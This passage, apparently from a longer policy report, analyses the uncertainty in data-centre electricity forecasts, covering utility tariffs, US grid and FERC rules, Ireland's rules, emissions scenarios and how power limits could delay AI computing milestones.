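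Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW by September 2025. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of the original amount. This shows how little developers had risked by making the earlier requests, but some of the other 24 GW may have been real projects that they took to places with easier terms.

The 5.6 GW is only part of AEP Ohio's expected demand. Including contracts signed before the tariff, the utility had almost 18 GW of data-centre agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Customers with the older contracts are exempt from the new terms for now. Developers are still proposing large projects. In March 2026, AEP (2026) announced plans for a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio, whose developer has committed to pay $4.2 billion for transmission.

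### Remedies and their weaknesses

Minimum payments give developers a reason to request only the capacity they need. Even data centres that get built often use less than they request. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by the Californian utility PG&E, which found that data centres' peak demand averaged 67% of their nameplate load. Under terms like Ohio's, a site that contracted for 100 MW and peaked at 67 MW would still pay for 85 MW.

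AEP Ohio's tariff covers the infrastructure that delivers power, not the plants that generate it, so it affects PJM's capacity prices only indirectly, through the demand forecast. A 12-year contract also ends well before a new line wears out, and a bankrupt developer may not pay. Deposits deter small speculators more than rich companies, which can afford to reserve power they may not want.

Readiness tests require evidence that a project is real, such as a signed contract or the start of construction. PJM has no connection queue of its own for data centres and relies on utilities to report expected demand. For its 2027 forecast, it requires firm commitments for near-term projects, and utilities must ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Customers could still give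 false answers. A more basic problem is that few developers sign contracts ten years ahead, when planners have to start on a transmission line. A forecast that counted only contracts would be reliable for the next few years and too low after that.

A flexible connection lets a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. In the illustration above, flexibility lowers the cost of a missing GW. If that cost fell from 3 units to 1, the utility would need to build 6 GW instead of 8. The IEA recommends such connections. It expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which could help them get through short interruptions. Longer interruptions are harder to handle because operators must either idle expensive chips or run their own generators, which often burn diesel or gas.

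In scenario planning, planners assume that no single forecast is likely to be right, so they test each investment against a range of futures and favour investments that make sense in most of them. For example, a new plant that is needed in seven of nine scenarios is probably a safe choice, though not if those seven were all optimistic about demand. Georgia Power instead runs thousands of simulations of which projects will go ahead, and uses the median result to adjust its forecast. The simulations give it probabilities, but if shortages cost three times as much as unused supply, the utility needs to add a margin to the median.

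Shared data would help with all of these methods. Utilities could find duplicate requests, and developers could report how long their past projects took and how much power they drew. But companies often treat such details as trade secrets, and even complete records would not show how much AI people will use in 2035.

### Federal rules, and Ireland's alternative

On 18 June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. It asked them to address faster studies, who pays for transmission, data centres with their own power plants, services for flexible users, and studies of power plants built near large users. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the orders did not themselves change any rules.

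The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new power plants and large users together, finish in one year instead of two, and apply stricter financial tests earlier. While it upgrades the grid, it would also offer interim service to data centres that can limit their electricity use. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

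Large electricity buyers oppose the proposal. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that it would slow connections for both power plants and customers. FERC has also shown that it will limit what PJM can impose. In October it rejected most of an earlier plan, which would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

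The US House of Representatives passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act on 15 September 2026, but it can become law only if the Senate passes it too. EPSA welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026) as a way to separate real demand from speculative or duplicate requests. EPSA represents independent power companies, which compete with utilities that want to build plants at customers' expense.

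Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, has gone further. In December 2025 its energy regulator decided that large new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request. After a transition of several years, they must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power generated in Ireland. The rule moves much of the risk of a wrong forecast to developers. Its weakness is that the simplest way to provide dependable generation is to build a gas plant.

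### Emissions under different forecasts

The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of global power-sector emissions. Their electricity use more than doubles in its central projection, so the IEA must expect cleaner power. If emissions per unit of electricity in its low and high cases matched those in the central projection, the total would range from about 280 to 480 million tonnes.

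In the United States, growth in data centres could have a larger effect on the power sector. In Rhodium's baseline, data centres use 12% of the country's electricity in 2035. In the fast-growth case they use 18%, and the power sector's emissions are 6 to 13% higher than in the baseline, an extra 61 to 148 million tonnes. Emissions still fall from their 2024 level, but by 6 to 22%, compared with 17 to 27% in the baseline. Carter and colleagues note that technology companies could offset part of the increase if they keep their commitments to buy clean power.

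A forecast that is too low can raise emissions because clean supply takes time to build. Rhodium found that developers could add little new capacity by 2030 in response to faster growth, so existing gas and coal plants would supply 55 to 85% of the extra power. By 2035 developers would have time to build, and most of the new capacity would be solar and wind if clean technology were cheap, or gas if gas were cheap.

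If a forecast is too high, utilities may build gas plants for data centres that are never built. Because the construction money has already been spent, a plant's owner may still run it for decades whenever the price of power covers the cost of fuel. Surplus solar and wind farms are less of a problem for the climate because they can displace coal and gas even without the data centres, though their owners may earn less than they hoped. Transmission lines and batteries are also useful under many forecasts. The climate case for building ahead of demand is therefore stronger for solar, wind, transmission and batteries than for gas.

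### On-site gas

Many US developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants beside their data centres. The IEA expects such plants to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. BloombergNEF forecasts much higher US growth, which would require 48 GW by 2035 unless grid connections speed up.

On-site plants protect other customers from stranded costs, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. BloombergNEF's 48 GW is roughly the demand that the grid could not serve, so meeting it might take 62 to 82 GW of gas plants. Because turbines are in short supply, building on-site plants may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection.

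At 50% utilisation, 48 GW of data centres would use 210 TWh a year. If gas plants supplied all of it, emitting roughly 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit 84 to 105 million tonnes a year. That is 24 to 30% of the emissions the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. Emissions will depend largely on whether on-site gas is temporary. A data centre that later connects to the grid could keep its gas plant for emergencies, but a developer who has paid for the turbines will want to use them.

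### What companies have to disclose

In a 2023 commentary, De Vries suggested that regulators consider requiring environmental disclosures specific to AI, covering its supply chain. If companies had to report AI's electricity use, researchers would not need to infer it from chip packaging. The IEA also calls for more disclosure, to improve forecasts and help grid operators match investment to demand.

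The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use, renewable energy and reuse of waste heat every year, under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and detailed rules from 2024. The EU publishes totals by country but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The rules do not separate AI from other computing, and they cover only sites already in operation, so they provide little information about the planned projects that make forecasts so uncertain.

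The EU's AI Act comes closer to what de Vries proposed. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document each new model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but need not publish it. The documentation covers the energy used to train a model but not the electricity used to answer queries.

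## What does the uncertainty mean for forecasts of AI computing power?

A forecast of AI computing power implies a demand for electricity, because computation takes energy. The electricity that companies can obtain also limits how much computation they can do. An error in an electricity forecast therefore matters most if electricity is what limits growth.

### From electricity to calculations

The conversion is a multiplication:

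computation = power × time × calculations per joule × utilisation ÷ overheads

A joule is the energy used by drawing one watt for one second. Utilisation here is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that a program achieves, not a share of power. Overheads are the electricity used for cooling and for anything else outside the computing equipment.

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that runs OpenAI's work on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, gives a realistic value for calculations per joule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expected the site to match one million of Nvidia's older H100 chips by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at 824 MW. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the site can do roughly 1.2 × 10¹² calculations per joule. For a 1 GW site running for 100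 days:

- 10⁹ watts × 8.64 million seconds = 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules
- Divided by 1.3 for overheads = 6.6 × 10¹⁵ joules for the computing equipment
- At 1.2 × 10¹² calculations per joule = 8 × 10²⁷ calculations at full speed
- At 30% utilisation = 2.4 × 10²⁷ calculations

That is about five times the computation behind xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The 30% comes from a similar example in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The overhead figure is near the middle of the 20 to 50% that Epoch AI gives for large AI sites. With 40% utilisation and 20% overheads, the result would be 3.5 × 10²⁷, almost 50% higher. Starting from the chips' own power rating requires a larger overhead, because the rest of the server and the network also draw power. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rating by 2.5 to get the whole facility's power.

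A computing forecast does not settle how much power AI will need, because the formula also depends on chip efficiency and the length of training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. On today's chips, a 100-day run of that size would need about 84 GW. If chips do 40% more calculations per joule each year until 2030, the same run would need 22 GW. Stretching it to nine months would cut that to about 8 GW.

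### What efficiency adds

The IEA puts the improvement in performance per watt of leading AI chips at 30 to 40% a year. At 35%, computing power would multiply by about 4.5 in five years (1.35⁵) with no extra electricity, and by about 9 if electricity use doubled. In the IEA's Base Case, electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, which would allow about 13 times as much computation, or growth of about 70% a year.

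Records for the largest single site support the upper end of the IEA's range. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Together these rates imply an efficiency gain of about 43% a year. But these records describe new sites with the newest chips. Epoch AI found a gain of only 26% a year across a broader set of chips used for machine learning. An operator with no extra electricity gets the full benefit of newer chips only by replacing all its old ones.

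Chip sales have been growing much faster than the IEA's projection allows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With a 35% annual gain in efficiency, the electricity those chips need grows about 1.85-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. If that figure grew 1.85-fold a year for five more years, it would reach about 650 GW, nearly six times what the equipment in all the world's data centres could draw in 2025.

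None of the electricity forecasts discussed here comes close to that, so a computing forecast that extends the sales trend to 2030 contradicts all of them. The sales trend is more likely to break than the electricity forecasts are to be that far off. Sales growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, although Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024.

### BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario

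In July 2026 BloombergNEF tested its own forecast of data-centre capacity against an outlook for AI chip sales from Bloomberg Intelligence, a sister research group. It calculated that, if nothing else held construction back, those chips would fill 325 GW of capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, 207 GW of it in the United States. That is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF's site-based forecast for 2033, which takes energy constraints into account. The gap in 2030 is 42 GW, Utility Dive reported. The true shortfall would be larger, because the chip scenario leaves out servers that do not run AI.

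BloombergNEF lists four developments that could close the gap:

- Operators replace chips sooner, to make room for more efficient ones.
- More of the chips go to other countries.
- Companies buy fewer chips than the sales outlook assumes.
- Developers build data centres and power supply at unprecedented speed.

These would affect computing power very differently. Early replacement would let computation keep growing on the same electricity, though discarding the old chips would be expensive. Sending chips abroad would leave the world total unchanged, and only lower purchases would reduce it. BloombergNEF already assumes some shift abroad, since its US share is 64%, while Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022.

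Faster construction seems the least likely way to close the whole gap. BloombergNEF does not think the credible on-site gas plants announced so far are enough to meet demand in the chip scenario unless the grid can connect data centres much faster. Another 50 GW of on-site gas projects have no timeline.

### Which bottleneck comes first

Chips, buildings and power supply are built over overlapping periods, so the one that takes longest does not necessarily limit computing power the most. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for chip factories, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* for large sites, and Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* for power equipment.

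| Bottleneck | Limit or lead time |
|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027 |
| Chip factories | About 2 years to upgrade one, 4 to 5 years to build a new one |
| A 1 GW data centre | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction |
| Large transformers | 1 to 3 years |
| Gas engines | 1 to 3 years |
| Large gas turbines | 2 to 4 years, with order books often full to between 2028 and 2030 |
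| US grid connections | At most 10 GW of new data-centre demand in any year so far |

Memory is probably the first limit worldwide. Companies can move a project to a country with spare power or burn gas on site, but they cannot run a server without memory. In the United States, the grid is at least as limiting. If 64 to 72% of the 25 GW went there, US sites would have to power 16 to 18 GW of new AI servers a year, plus cooling. That is well above the grid's 10 GW record, so developers would need on-site plants for much of the difference.

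If memory makers catch up with demand, power is likely to limit US AI computing more than memory does after 2027, because many turbines ordered now will not arrive until the end of the decade. BloombergNEF's projected 42 GW gap in 2030 also supports this.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. If that is right, new power stations far from the sites will do little to increase computing power without the lines and transformers to connect them.

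### Whether power will stop frontier training

The largest training runs are the hardest loads to supply, because they need so much power in one place. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written by EPRI (the electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The forecast starts from training computation growing four to five times a year. Better chips and longer runs reduce the power needed for a given amount of computation, so the forecast has power growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year.

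Developers may soon stop increasing computation by making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run makes little economic sense. Developers would then have to use more chips at once, and so more power, or accept slower growth in computation.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate is within the same range. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that the largest runs will need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, and that all US AI data centres will need up to 100 GW. Ostrovsky says US supply will "probably" keep up. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can pay extra for power that is available quickly. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre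 online in 122 days.

Flexibility could help too. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the existing US grid could accommodate 76 GW of new demand. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, so no single plant can supply a 10 GW training run. Companies could instead spread the run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, and Google DeepMind has already trained models on more than one campus.

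Others think power is already the main limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US computing capacity. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that chips no longer get faster without large increases in power and changes to the whole system around them. Calculations per joule are still rising by about 40% a year, but demand for computation is growing faster. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, takes a position between the two camps, leaving open whether chips, grid connections, capital or politics will be the most important constraint.

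Epoch AI's case is stronger for individual training runs than for the industry as a whole. A 10 GW run would use a tenth of the 100 GW that US AI data centres might have by then, and a company short of power can prioritise its most important model. A developer can also pay to move up the queue for turbines, but developers cannot all be near the front. The EPRI paper does not model supply constraints in detail, and Epoch AI itself says that growth to the upper end of the range may not be feasible.

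### How far an electricity error moves a milestone

The US capacity forecasts for 2030 run from 98 to 183 GW, a factor of almost two. For 2035, consumption in the IEA's Lift-Off Case is 1.7 times that in its Headwinds Case in the April 2026 projections, compared with about 2.4 times in those of April 2025. If computation keeps growing at a steady rate, having half the expected power delays any given amount of computation by:

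delay in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (yearly growth factor)

At fourfold annual growth, the delay is six months. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, which makes the delay about five months. BloombergNEF's 63 GW gap would mean a delay of less than three months.

If power is the limit, growth itself slows, and the delay becomes much longer. The table shows how long computation would take to grow 100-fold at each of four growth rates.

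| Yearly growth in computation | Delay from having half the power | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (frontier training since 2020) | 5 months | 3 years |
| 2.5 times (chips sold since 2024) | 9 months | 5 years |
| 1.7 times (IEA Base Case electricity, 35% efficiency gain) | 16 months | 9 years |
| 1.35 times (efficiency gain alone) | 28 months | 15 years |

The computing power used for training can grow faster than the world's total AI computing power for a while. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of that total in 2025. Even if they used all of it, they would have only three to five times as much. If training grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would use up that gain in about two years. The companies could also give final training runs a larger share of their own chips, but they need those chips to serve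 users as well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to answer requests is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year.

Growth in AI computing power could slow even with plenty of electricity. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns, which makes investors more cautious. On that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. AI companies' spending shows little sign of this slowdown so far. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, up from the 2.2-fold growth it had assumed for OpenAI.

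The expected date of a milestone depends less on the choice of forecast if the milestone is defined by what AI can do rather than by computation. The computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved roughly every eight months, which is equivalent to computing power growing another 2.8-fold a year. Combining this with the table's fastest and IEA-based growth rates cuts the time for a 100-fold gain to 1.7 and 3 years respectively, so the gap shrinks from six years to little more than one. This assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace, but researchers find many improvements by running experiments, and a power shortage would leave fewer chips for those experiments.
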